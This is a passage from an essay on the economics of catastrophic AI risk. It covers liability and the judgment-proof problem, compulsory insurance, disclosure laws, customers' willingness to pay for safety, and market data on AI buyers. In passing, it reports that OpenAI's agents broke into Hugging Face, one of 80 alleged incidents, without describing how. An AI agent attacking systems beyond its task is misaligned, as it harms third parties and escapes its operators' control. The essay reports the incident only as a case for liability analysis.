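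Bonta says that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted every agent or every misleading statement, the total could be much larger. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, which could cost it far more, though it may be hard to say what profit a failed test produced. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found.

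California has made such cases somewhat easier to win. A state law signed in 2025 bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of her case, which Bengio and colleagues say can be hard because harms are difficult to trace to a particular design choice and developers do not publish everything about how they manage risk.

### When the loss is larger than the company

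Suppose the victims' lawyers overcome all of this, and a court orders a developer worth $800 billion to pay for a catastrophe that did $5 trillion of damage. Even if the victims receive every share in the company, they recover at most 16% of their losses.

They would almost certainly get less, because most of an AI developer's value is the profit investors expect it to earn in future, and few would expect much from a company that had just caused a catastrophe. A bigger company would not solve the problem either. Anthropic's market value passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading, and $2 trillion would cover at most 40% of the loss.

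A company that cannot pay the damages it could owe is judgment-proof. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed the effect on safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Write *x* for what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) for the chance of an accident and *L* for the loss. Strict liability leads a company that can pay in full to choose the *x* that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *L*,

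which is also the total cost to society. If its assets *A* are smaller than *L*, it can lose only *A*, and it minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *A*.

The developer therefore spends too little on precautions. For example, a precaution that costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of the $5 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.9% prevents an expected loss of $5 billion, so it is well worth taking. But it reduces the developer's own expected loss by only $0.8 billion (0.1% of $800 billion), so the developer saves money by skipping it.

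Shavell showed that a negligence rule can do better in this situation, because a careful company owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. By spending the $2 billion, the developer avoids a 1% chance of losing $800 billion, an expected loss of $8 billion, so it takes the precaution. But this works only if a court can judge afterwards which precautions were reasonable, and the developer expects the court to get it right. People do not yet agree on what counts as reasonable care in building an advanced AI system.

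Both calculations also assume that the developer would survive a catastrophe if nobody sued. But its customers could leave and governments could shut it down. Its shareholders would then lose the $800 billion with or without a trial, so the threat of damages would give the company no further reason to prevent the catastrophe. And if the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Still, the prospect of losing $800 billion already gives such a company a reason to avoid the catastrophe, so it would take some of the outside harm into account even without liability.

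The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a remedy for this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages in small cases, where the developer can pay, to account for the risk of catastrophes whose damages nobody could collect. Suppose an accident had a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming the $5 trillion catastrophe. The developer could not have paid $4.2 trillion of that, so the court would add a hundred-thousandth of $4.2 trillion, or $42 million, to the ordinary damages.

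Weil's proposal would make an incident like the Hugging Face attack expensive for the developer while it could still learn from it. However, courts would have to estimate very small probabilities, on which experts disagree enormously. Courts could also award punitive damages only if someone sued, and the US Supreme Court has said that these should rarely reach ten times the ordinary compensation, which limits them when the accident itself did little harm.

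### What compulsory insurance could add

Governments make drivers buy insurance partly because many drivers could not pay for the injuries they might cause. A similar law for AI developers would give victims a source of compensation beyond the developer's own assets, and it would turn a remote liability into a yearly cost. If an insurer estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident costing $100 billion, it would have to charge at least $100 million a year for full cover. The developer would need to recover that from its customers, even if no accident ever happened.

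The premium could also depend on how careful the developer is. If an insurer inspected the developer's testing and concluded that the chance was only 1 in 2,000, it could offer the same cover for $50 million. A careful developer would then have lower costs than a careless one, and its prices would reflect the difference.

Insurers might give nonprofits an advantage that customers don't. Like the daughter choosing a nursing home, an insurer bears the loss if care is poor and cannot see everything the managers do, so it might charge a nonprofit less. This is untested, and an insurer that could inspect a developer properly wouldn't need to consider its legal form.

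Shavell found in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* (2005) that compulsory insurance works well when insurers can observe how careful the insured is and charge accordingly. If they can't, a fully insured company pays the same premium however careless it is, and it may take even less care than an uninsured one with its own assets at risk. Developers know far more about their systems than any insurer does, so insurers would also need inspection to judge how careful a developer is.

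The size of the possible losses limits insurance even more. Aon, an insurance broker, put the capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure the insurance companies, at a little over $700 billion in 2025. That money also has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes, and all of it would cover only about 14% of a $5 trillion loss. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to work out a premium. They normally rely on their clients' accidents being independent, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a few models underpin products in many sectors. One fault could lead to claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

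The nuclear industry shows how much such a scheme can cover. US law has required reactor operators to hold insurance since 1957. Each now buys $500 million of private cover per site, and if an accident costs more than that, all the operators share the bill up to a total of roughly $16 billion. This gives every operator a reason to worry about the others' safety, and the cost of the cover goes into the price of electricity. The operators owe nothing above the limit, and Congress decides what to do. A $16 billion limit would cover about 0.3% of the $5 trillion.

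### What the disclosure laws make developers pay

The AI safety laws passed so far mostly penalize developers for secrecy, whereas insurance and damages charge them for the harm itself. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. The EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice go further, requiring providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

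The maximum penalties differ widely. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose AI up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, while $1 million is about ten minutes of revenue.

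None of this money goes to victims. The fines depend on whether the developer followed the rules and do not grow with the harm. A developer that published an honest safety plan, followed it and reported everything on time could cause a disaster without owing California anything under SB 53. It might still owe damages under ordinary tort law, but it would face the same limits on what it could pay. Neither California's nor New York's law requires developers to carry insurance.

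To comply with the law, developers have to pay for evaluations, security staff and incident reporting before any accident happens. This is an advantage over damages, which a company can't pay in full if the loss is larger than the company is worth. Every developer the law covers has to pay for these measures, so a careless one can't undercut a careful one by skipping them. To that extent, customers already pay to protect outsiders, whether they want to or not. The amount is probably small compared with the harm at stake. Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to say how the EU and Californian requirements would affect risk.

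Publication can also make lawsuits easier. A court can compare a developer's safety plan with what the developer did, and people may learn from an incident report that they were harmed. California alleges, as part of its case against OpenAI, that the company's public promises about safety were deceptive. If such claims succeed, developers will have a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise as little as the law allows.

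The EU's revised directive on defective products, though not written mainly for AI, is the law that comes closest to making developers pay for harm to strangers. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, even if she didn't buy it. She has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but a court may presume either one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a European company in Hugging Face's position would need another ground to sue on.

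## Would customers pay to protect themselves or strangers?

Courts, insurers and regulators make developers pay for only part of the harm they might do to outsiders. Customers could make up some of the difference by choosing a more careful developer even when its product costs more. A customer might do this because a catastrophe could kill her too, or because she cares about the other people it could kill.

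### One cent's worth of protection

Economists measure what safety is worth to people by the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, their value of a statistical life is $10 million, the total they would pay to prevent one death on average. US government agencies use figures of about that size when they write safety rules.

Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9%. For a customer whose value of life is $10 million, the precaution is worth 0.001 × $10 million, or $10,000. For a million such customers, it is worth $10 billion in total. If it costs the developer $2 billion, each customer could pay $2,000 more and still be $8,000 better off.

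But she decides only for herself. If all purchases are equal and each moves the outcome by a millionth, her extra $2,000 buys a millionth of the $10,000 benefit, which is one cent. Whatever the other customers do, she is $1,999.99 better off keeping her money, and if they pay, she still gets almost all of the protection. The same is true for each of them, so if they all think like this, nobody pays and each loses the $8,000 net benefit. Leaving others to pay for something one will enjoy anyway is called free riding.

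The precaution might instead be all or nothing, with the developer taking it only if at least half of its customers choose a more expensive, safer version. The customer's choice then matters only if the others split exactly evenly. Even if each of the others were equally likely to choose either version, the chance of an even split would be about 1 in 1,250, which makes her choice worth about $8. If they are even slightly more likely to choose one version, her choice is worth almost nothing.

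Even if all customers agreed to pay, they would still be exposed to other developers' mistakes. A careful developer can remove only the risk from its own systems, plus whatever it removes by drawing business away from careless rivals. If it has a tenth of the market and a catastrophe could start with any developer, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the total risk would be a large achievement.

### Buyers large enough to matter

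The one-cent result depends on the buyer having very little influence on the outcome and counting only one life. The table compares her with two larger buyers, using invented figures and assuming that each buyer's influence matches its share of the developer's sales.

| Buyer | What it stands to lose | Worth of a 0.1-point cut in the risk | Share of sales | Worth of its own purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
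| One of a million subscribers | One life, at $10 million | $10,000 | One millionth | 1 cent |
| A company worth $500 billion | The whole company | $500 million | 5% | $25 million |
| A government with 340 million citizens | All their lives | $3.4 trillion | 1% | $34 billion |

The company might well pay something, but it would ignore the benefit to everyone else and 95% of the benefit to itself, because that 95% depends on what other customers do. The government would pay a great deal if whoever signs the contract counts the citizens' lives. But an official who buys chatbots for a tax office has a budget for running the tax office, and nobody will reward her for spending it on preventing pandemics.

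### What everyone together should be willing to spend

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimated what the United States should spend on this risk if it acted as one. He started from the covid pandemic, when the country gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, each person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

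In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Because nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of runs, because the risk was very small or the money did little to reduce it.

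One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), Jones said the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Growiec and Prettner (2025), using a different model in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also calculated that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would spend heavily, giving up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid the danger, even at the low probabilities they ascribe to the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

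Jones's baseline gives no weight to future generations, so it rests entirely on the self-interest of people alive now. It might seem to follow that customers have a strong selfish reason to pay for safety. They have one as a group, but the model has a single decision-maker who chooses what everyone will spend. Jones's test for whether the group should spend anything at all is approximately

ξ × *T* × *W* > 1,

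where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years of spending, and *W* is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, as a multiple of a year's GDP. At the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the group should spend.

When people decide separately, someone who spends a dollar bears its full cost but raises total spending by only 1/*N* as much as if all *N* people spent a dollar. The left side of her test is therefore 3/*N*. If the country split into five equal blocs that each looked after itself, the figure would be 0.6 and no bloc would spend anything. For one customer among a million, it is 0.000003.

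So the large estimates measure how much people lose by failing to act together, but do not predict what any individual will pay. Jones himself writes that what AI developers do has "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

### Buyers who protect themselves at others' expense

Self-interest can also lead buyers to choose products that make strangers less safe. Heavy cars are the best-studied example. When two cars collide, extra weight in one makes its occupants more likely to survive and the people in the other car more likely to die. *Pounds That Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2014) used US crash records to compare vehicles of the same weight, and found that being hit by one that was 1,000 pounds heavier raised the chance of a death by 40% to 50%. It estimated the total cost to other people as equivalent to a petrol tax of 97 cents a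 gallon, or $136 billion a year.

Car buyers care about safety, and carmakers advertise it. But a family that buys a heavy car to protect its children pays nothing extra for the danger to other people, and it has more reason to buy one if its neighbours already have. A market can therefore respond strongly to customers' demand for safety and still provide too little safety overall.

AI may produce cases like this. A bank that wants to protect its network would choose the system that is best at finding security holes, but another customer could use the same skill to break into a hospital. The comparison with cars is limited, because a car's weight both protects its owner and endangers others, whereas many precautions against catastrophe would take nothing from the buyer's own protection. The bank loses no security if its supplier also refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous virus. Self-interest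 gives the buyer no reason to oppose such a precaution, but only enough reason to pay about one cent for it.

### Paying to help people one cannot see

The other motive is concern for strangers, and here contract failure theory is more favourable to nonprofits than the sceptical argument may suggest. One of Hansmann's main examples was CARE, a charity that sends food to hungry people overseas. Someone who gives CARE $50 will never meet the people she wants to feed and can't tell whether the food arrived. Because CARE can't pay out profits, she has the same partial assurance that the daughter gets from a nonprofit nursing home.

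The people CARE helps are not party to the donations that fund it, just as the victims of an AI catastrophe would not be party to a software subscription. Contract failure theory can therefore cover harm to strangers, but only if patrons want to protect them and cannot check whether their money does so. If the daughter had cared about the smoke from her father's home, and the county had published no readings, she might have preferred a nonprofit for the neighbours' sake as well as his.

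Hansmann also discussed listener-supported radio, which anyone with a receiver can enjoy for free. Many listeners free ride, but enough send money to keep some stations on the air. He considered whether a commercial station could win the same trust by contract, for example by promising that its owners would take no more than 5% of its income. Each listener would then have to understand the promise and check that the station kept it. Under nonprofit law, a station makes one promise to all its listeners, and the state enforces it.

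A radio station needs only enough donors to cover its costs, since extra listeners cost it nothing. A minority of customers could likewise fund a precaution that costs only money. If 5% of a developer's million customers paid an extra $100 a year, that would fund $5 million of testing that protects everyone. But this does not work for a precaution that makes the product slower or less capable, because the other 95% would notice and could leave.

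A buyer who cares even slightly about strangers would value her purchase at far more than one cent. If 8 billion people each value their lives at $10 million, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the chance of extinction is worth $10,000 to each of them, or $80 trillion in total. A purchase that moves the outcome by a millionth is therefore worth $80 million to humanity. If the buyer gives each stranger's life one millionth of the weight she gives her own, the purchase is worth $80 to her, compared with one cent if she counts only herself. The number of people at risk raises the purchase's value to her only if she cares about them.

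This is the best argument against the claim that customers will pay little to prevent harm to others. It assumes, however, that a customer's concern grows in proportion to the number of people in danger, which often isn't true. *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges et al., 1993) reports a survey that asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If customers think about AI the same way, they might pay the same few dollars to prevent a disaster of any size. A survey about birds is weak evidence of what people would pay to protect humanity, though.

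### Does the extra money buy extra safety?

Hansmann treated donors and customers alike, as patrons who cannot check what they are paying for. In *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982), the legal scholar Ira Ellman objected that they face different problems. Someone who buys a carrot knows what her money bought. A parent who pays for child care knows that the nursery has admitted her child, and is unsure only how good the care is. But a donor to CARE, even if she knows that it is feeding people, cannot tell whether her gift led it to provide any more food. Ellman called this the problem of monitoring marginal impact, and he thought contract failure theory should apply only to donors.

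A customer who pays an AI developer extra to protect strangers is also a donor. She is in the parent's position for the part of the price that buys the product, but in that of CARE's donor for the extra $100 that she hopes will pay for more testing. The developer might have done the same tests without her money. It might also spend her $100 on testing and move $100 of its own from testing to something else.

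Ellman granted that a ban on paying out profits helps donors, and he used the work of the economist Estelle James to explain why. A business that receives a gift has no reason to produce more, so it will keep the money, whereas a nonprofit must spend it on its activities. The donor might have preferred a different activity, but she is better off with any of them than with a dividend.

This reasoning is less reassuring when applied to AI. A relief charity's possible activities are mostly harmless, but a nonprofit developer can lawfully spend a customer's extra $100 on computing power for a more capable and more dangerous system. A customer who fears catastrophe might rather see the money go to shareholders for personal spending, which nonprofit law forbids. To attract her, a nonprofit would need rules about how it spends money on research, in addition to the usual rules about who may receive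 its profits.

Very large donors can partly avoid the problem. As Ellman observed, someone who pays for a whole building can be fairly confident that the university would not otherwise have built it. Foundations and government agencies also write their own conditions into their grants. A government could pay a developer for an entire programme of safety tests and send inspectors to check the work. But a buyer with that much power can demand the same terms from a for-profit company, so the customer with the most reason to pay for safety is also the one who least needs the developer to be a nonprofit.

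Ellman also suggested that donors may prefer nonprofits for reasons unrelated to checking quality. Some people think it is wrong to profit from nursing the sick, whatever the standard of care. If customers felt the same about technology that could kill everyone, a nonprofit developer would have an advantage that contract failure theory does not predict. Ellman did not measure how many people feel this way, and people who prefer nonprofits when it costs them nothing may not do so when the nonprofit's product is much more expensive or performs much worse.

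Hansmann accepted part of the distinction. In *Consumer Perceptions of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1981), a reply to a critic, he wrote that he had always considered contract failure "a much weaker phenomenon" for the services that nonprofits sell than for those that donors fund. People who buy a service for themselves can judge at least some of it. About five in six private nursing homes were for-profit at the time, as were 73% of sporting and recreational camps and 57% of day-care centres in 1977. He thought customers mostly compare prices and the quality they can see. The nonprofit form matters when the competing homes look much the same, or when the customer is too frail or inexperienced to trust her own judgement.

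Even where customers bear all the harm themselves, nonprofits usually win a minority of the market. Nonprofit status gives the strongest assurance to people who pay to benefit strangers, and a developer that depends on sales may have few such customers.

### Experiments with a third party in the room

Laboratory markets offer the most direct evidence on how many people will pay to protect strangers. In Bartling, Weber and Yao's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), some participants acted as firms and others as consumers, with real money at stake. Firms could make a cheap product that took 60 units from a third participant who had no part in the sale, or a harmless one that cost 10 units more to make. Consumers got the same benefit from either product.

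Many consumers paid more for the harmless product. In the Swiss sessions it made up a little under half of sales, and the pattern mostly held when the experimenters added competing sellers or gave consumers less information. A consumer who bore the full extra cost gave up 10 units to spare a stranger a loss of 60, so she acted as though the stranger's loss counted at least a sixth as much as her own.

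The harmless product's share was much smaller in China, roughly a sixth, although participants there showed as much concern for others as the Swiss when they made choices outside a market. In both countries, people cared less about the third party when buying than when choosing how to divide money. Falk and Szech (2013) reported a stronger effect of the same kind in *Morals and Markets*. About 46% of participants agreed to let a laboratory mouse die for €10, but when a buyer and a seller bargained over the mouse's life, about 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less.

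Catastrophic harm would fall on a great many people, so it matters whether buyers care less when a harm is spread out. Bartling, Valero and Weber (2019), in *On the scope of externalities in experimental markets*, compared a harm concentrated on one participant with one divided among many. Many people again paid to avoid the harm, and spreading it out made only a slight difference. This counts against the idea that buyers ignore diffuse harms. FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 2015 study and classes it as successful. Two of the replication's three authors also wrote the original, so confirmation by an independent team would make the result more secure.

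Income matters too. Bartling, Valero and Weber (2020), in *The Causal Effect of Income Growth on Consumer Social Responsibility*, ran a market for 30 periods in which the less harmful products cost more to make, and varied how much money consumers had. When consumers became richer, less harmful products made up a larger share of their purchases. Concern for strangers is therefore somewhat like a luxury. The finding may not apply to a purchasing manager, who spends her employer's money and may have no authority to spend it on strangers.

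People who care about harm to others may stay out of a market instead of paying more. Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, set up markets in which trading either did or did not harm third parties. When it did, people traded less, but the price depended mostly on the structure of the market. People with scruples stayed out, and those who remained traded on much the same terms as when no one was harmed. If this holds for AI, some of the people who worry most about catastrophe will not subscribe to anything. They would then add nothing to a careful developer's revenue, and it would have to compete for customers who worry less.

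The experiments show that buyers sometimes pay to protect strangers, but the experimental setting makes paying much easier than it would be in the AI market. In the experiments, the harm is certain, it follows directly from the purchase, and the buyer knows its exact size. The victim is usually another person in the same session. A firm choosing an AI system faces a tiny and disputed probability of harm, cannot observe the developer's precautions, and may give up performance as well as money. People who would pay 10 units to prevent a certain loss of 60 might pay nothing to slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe they do not quite believe in.

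### When many customers care

*Retailing Public Goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2007) models a market in which some consumers care about a public good, such as cleaner air, and competing firms can bundle it with an ordinary product. Firms do serve these consumers, but the market provides exactly as much of the public good as voluntary donations would. That is too little, because consumers who care free ride on each other.

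The shortfall can be large. Suppose 1,000 buyers each value total spending of *G* dollars on a precaution at 2√*G* dollars. An extra dollar of spending is then worth 1/√*G* dollars to each buyer. A buyer acting alone adds a dollar only while it is worth more than $1 to her, so spending stops once the total reaches $1. An extra dollar is worth 1,000/√*G* dollars to all the buyers together, so as a group they would do best with a total of $1 million.

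The gap is much smaller if each purchase lowers the risk by the same amount regardless of how many others have paid, as in the $80 calculation. It also shrinks if people enjoy giving. But someone who wants to lower the risk or enjoys giving could buy the most capable AI system on the market and send the $80 to a charity that works on AI safety. A careful nonprofit developer has to compete with such charities for altruistic money and with other developers for customers.

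In Besley and Ghatak's main model, the ethical firms are for-profit and consumers can see what they are buying. A nonprofit offers something extra only when consumers can't see this, and then the problem of proving what the extra money bought returns.

Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, found another obstacle, which they call dampening. If a consumer gives up beef for the climate's sake, the price of beef falls slightly and other people eat a little more of it. The share of her sacrifice that actually reduces production is roughly

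*S* / (*S* + *D*),

where *S* is how strongly producers respond to a change in price and *D* is how strongly other buyers do. If they respond equally, half of her effort is lost. A consumer who cares about results will take this into account and do less, even if she gives strangers' losses as much weight as her own. In their survey, most consumers cared mainly about results and on average expected some dampening, though many did not think of it. Those people behave more responsibly in a market for a single product, but they may do worse than the others when their choices spill over into other markets.

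Dampening would be strong in AI whenever developers are selling all their computing capacity, because *S* is then close to zero in the short run. If a customer who worries about catastrophe leaves a careless developer, that developer's price falls slightly and somebody else takes her place. If she moves to a careful nonprofit that is also at full capacity, the nonprofit's price rises slightly and one of its less worried customers may go to the careless developer. The higher price could help the nonprofit build more capacity over several years, but in the meantime the careless developer does as much business as before.

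## Do buyers of AI pay for safety?

In laboratory markets, many people give up money to spare a stranger a loss that would otherwise be certain. In the AI market, businesses say they care about the security of their data, and consumers say they would pay to keep theirs private. But nobody appears to have published a survey or experiment on what buyers of AI would pay to protect outsiders from a catastrophe. The evidence on that question is indirect and comes mostly from sales figures after events that made one developer look better or worse than another.

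### Why businesses say they choose a supplier

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers about AI, all at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*, officers who preferred proprietary models to open-source ones cited faster improvement, data security and a shortage of AI staff. They said rapid gains in capability had driven adoption. When buying AI products, 65% preferred established suppliers, because they trusted these suppliers more and found their products easier to buy and to connect to existing systems.

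None of these reasons concerns outsiders. "Trust" could include trust not to endanger strangers, but listed next to easy purchasing it more likely means trust to deliver the product and protect the buyer's files. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI, so it has an interest in the survey's main finding, that OpenAI leads the market. It has less incentive to distort the reasons buyers gave.

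The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 169 people at organisations with at least 100 employees in August, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Among other questions, VentureBeat asked what worried them about letting a model provider control the software that coordinates their AI agents. The most common answer, from 28%, was that the provider's system would not work flexibly with other models and tools (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Another 16% chose the difficulty of changing supplier. The respondents volunteered, and the results changed quickly between surveys. Microsoft had the leading platform in July and OpenAI in August, partly because different people answered.

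These surveys fit the sceptical argument but barely test it. Buyers who don't care about outsiders' safety won't list it among their reasons, but nor will buyers who care a great deal and cannot tell which developer is more careful. Contract failure theory predicts that nonprofits will attract this second group.

### What consumers say they would pay for

One experiment did put prices on things that users of AI cannot check. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, gave 1,999 American users of AI assistants six choices each between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in their monthly price and in whether:

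- people at the company read the user's conversations;
- the company trained its models on them; and
- the answers contained sponsored content.

Zou estimated how much each feature, and the price, changed the chance that someone would pick a plan. If *β* is the effect of a feature and *γ* is the (negative) effect of one extra dollar a month, the feature is worth −*β*/*γ* dollars a month. Users most valued keeping human readers out of their conversations, at $11.20 a month.

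A user can't see whether a stranger at the company is reading her messages, so a nonprofit might well be able to charge more for promising that nobody does. But participants in Zou's experiment paid nothing, and people often say they would pay more than they actually do. All the features Zou priced also protect the user herself.

Zou's respondents also ranked the companies they trusted. Among people who ranked both, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT. But Claude made the top three for only 41% of people who knew of it without using it, compared with 76% of its users. ChatGPT made the top three for 54% of people who had never used it, and Google's Gemini for 60%. If Anthropic's reputation for caution were drawing in customers, Claude should do well among people who know it only by reputation, but it does worse than these rivals. Some of the gap between users and non-users will be selection, since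 people who distrust a company tend not to use its product.

People favour safety when they answer as citizens. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 14,239 people chose between policies for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. They were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if its objective was safety, though the effect ranged from about 1 point in one country to 22 in another. However, the policies had no price, and because a policy binds everybody, a voter need not worry about free riders as a customer does.

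### Anthropic's rise among business customers

Anthropic presents itself as the developer that puts safety first, so its sales are a good place to look for a safety premium. The best public record comes from Ramp, which provides payment cards and pays bills for tens of thousands of American businesses. Each month it publishes the share of them that pay each AI developer. Anthropic's share rose from 0.03% in June 2023 to 7.94% in April 2025, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*, and then grew much faster.

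| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| February | 24.4% | about 35% |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The spring and autumn rows are probably not comparable. The spring figures show OpenAI's share peaking at about 36.5% in mid-2025, but the later figures put it at 40.6% in October 2025, so Ramp seems to have changed its method or its sample in between. Ramp's data also leave out many of the largest companies, which pay through other systems.

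Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks that performance and price cannot fully explain Anthropic's rise. He writes in Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* that among businesses buying AI for the first time and choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI, about 70% chose Anthropic. Its coding tool, Claude Code, cost more than OpenAI's Codex, which he considered roughly as good and on some tests better. Anthropic was also turning away business because it lacked computing power. Kharazian suggested that Claude had become "cool", and that choosing it might be a statement of identity.

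This is evidence against a crude version of the sceptical argument, in which customers look only at capability and price. If he is right, some companies pay extra because of who the developer is, and a nonprofit might be able to charge for that too. However, he infers the premium from his own judgement that the products were equal. VentureBeat credits much of the growth to Claude Code itself, and engineers who find it better at their work would pay more for it even if they didn't care about Anthropic's character. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending Ramp can assign to a department (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

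When Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April, Kharazian listed reasons to doubt that its lead would last. In Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, he wrote that Claude had got worse and had frequent outages. He also argued that Anthropic earns more when customers use more tokens, the units of text it bills for, which gives it a reason to "drive users to more expensive models" even where cheaper ones would do (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). He added that OpenAI has the same incentive.

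This complaint fits Hansmann's theory, because the customer has to rely on the seller's advice about which model she needs. An AI nonprofit could win her business by recommending the cheaper model. But that would protect her from being cheated, and she would have the same reason to choose the nonprofit whatever it did to protect outsiders from biological weapons.

More recent figures suggest that buyers choose on price and usefulness. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, grew fastest in October, when the share of Ramp's businesses paying it rose 2.2 points to 6.3%. Kharazian attributes this to its coding tools, a popular agent and abundant computing power. He also reports that 1% of businesses, mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies, provide 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. The share of businesses that pay a developer is therefore a poor guide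 to where the money goes.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). OpenAI had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Some of OpenAI's users began a boycott, and by 2 March Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*).

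Anthropic gave up government business to keep limits that mostly protect outsiders, and the consumer surge followed within days. Of the events of 2026, this one comes closest to a test of whether customers will reward a developer for protecting outsiders. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) interprets the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may be more closely aligned than critics had assumed.

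Their response cost them very little, though, because downloading an app is free. App rankings also don't show how many people paid for Claude or stopped paying for ChatGPT. ChatGPT was still far ahead in Zou's survey four months later, when 58% of users relied mainly on it and 7% on Claude. Without a similar survey from before February, nobody can tell how much of that 7% came from the dispute.

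The motives are also unclear. Some people may have switched because they disliked the president, and some Americans because they feared domestic surveillance of themselves. Even those who switched out of concern for others were reacting to a public refusal. A month of extra testing for dangerous capabilities would not make the news, and customers would have to take the developer's word for it.

The Pentagon dispute's effect on businesses looks modest. Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses rose by 4.9 percentage points in February, mostly before the backlash, and by 6.3 points in March, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026). If the share would otherwise have risen by 4.9 points again in March, and the dispute caused all of the difference, it brought in 1.4% of Ramp's businesses. But February's gain was already a record, so growth may have sped up in March for other reasons.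 Some companies may also have left or stayed away because the government's designation threatened firms that worked with both the government and Anthropic.

The government's conduct supports the sceptical argument. The Pentagon, the buyer with the most reason to pay for safety, wanted fewer restrictions and punished Anthropic for keeping them. The Pentagon would say that it, not a contractor, should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. But a developer cannot count on government demand for precautions when the officials who buy AI see them as obstacles. The courts have split over the punishment. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

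### Sales after the summer's incidents

If customers punish developers for harming outsiders, OpenAI's sales should have suffered after July. Customers could have reacted quickly, because many pay for what they use and can send less work to a supplier without cancelling anything. Many also already use several suppliers. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81% of companies used three or more model families.

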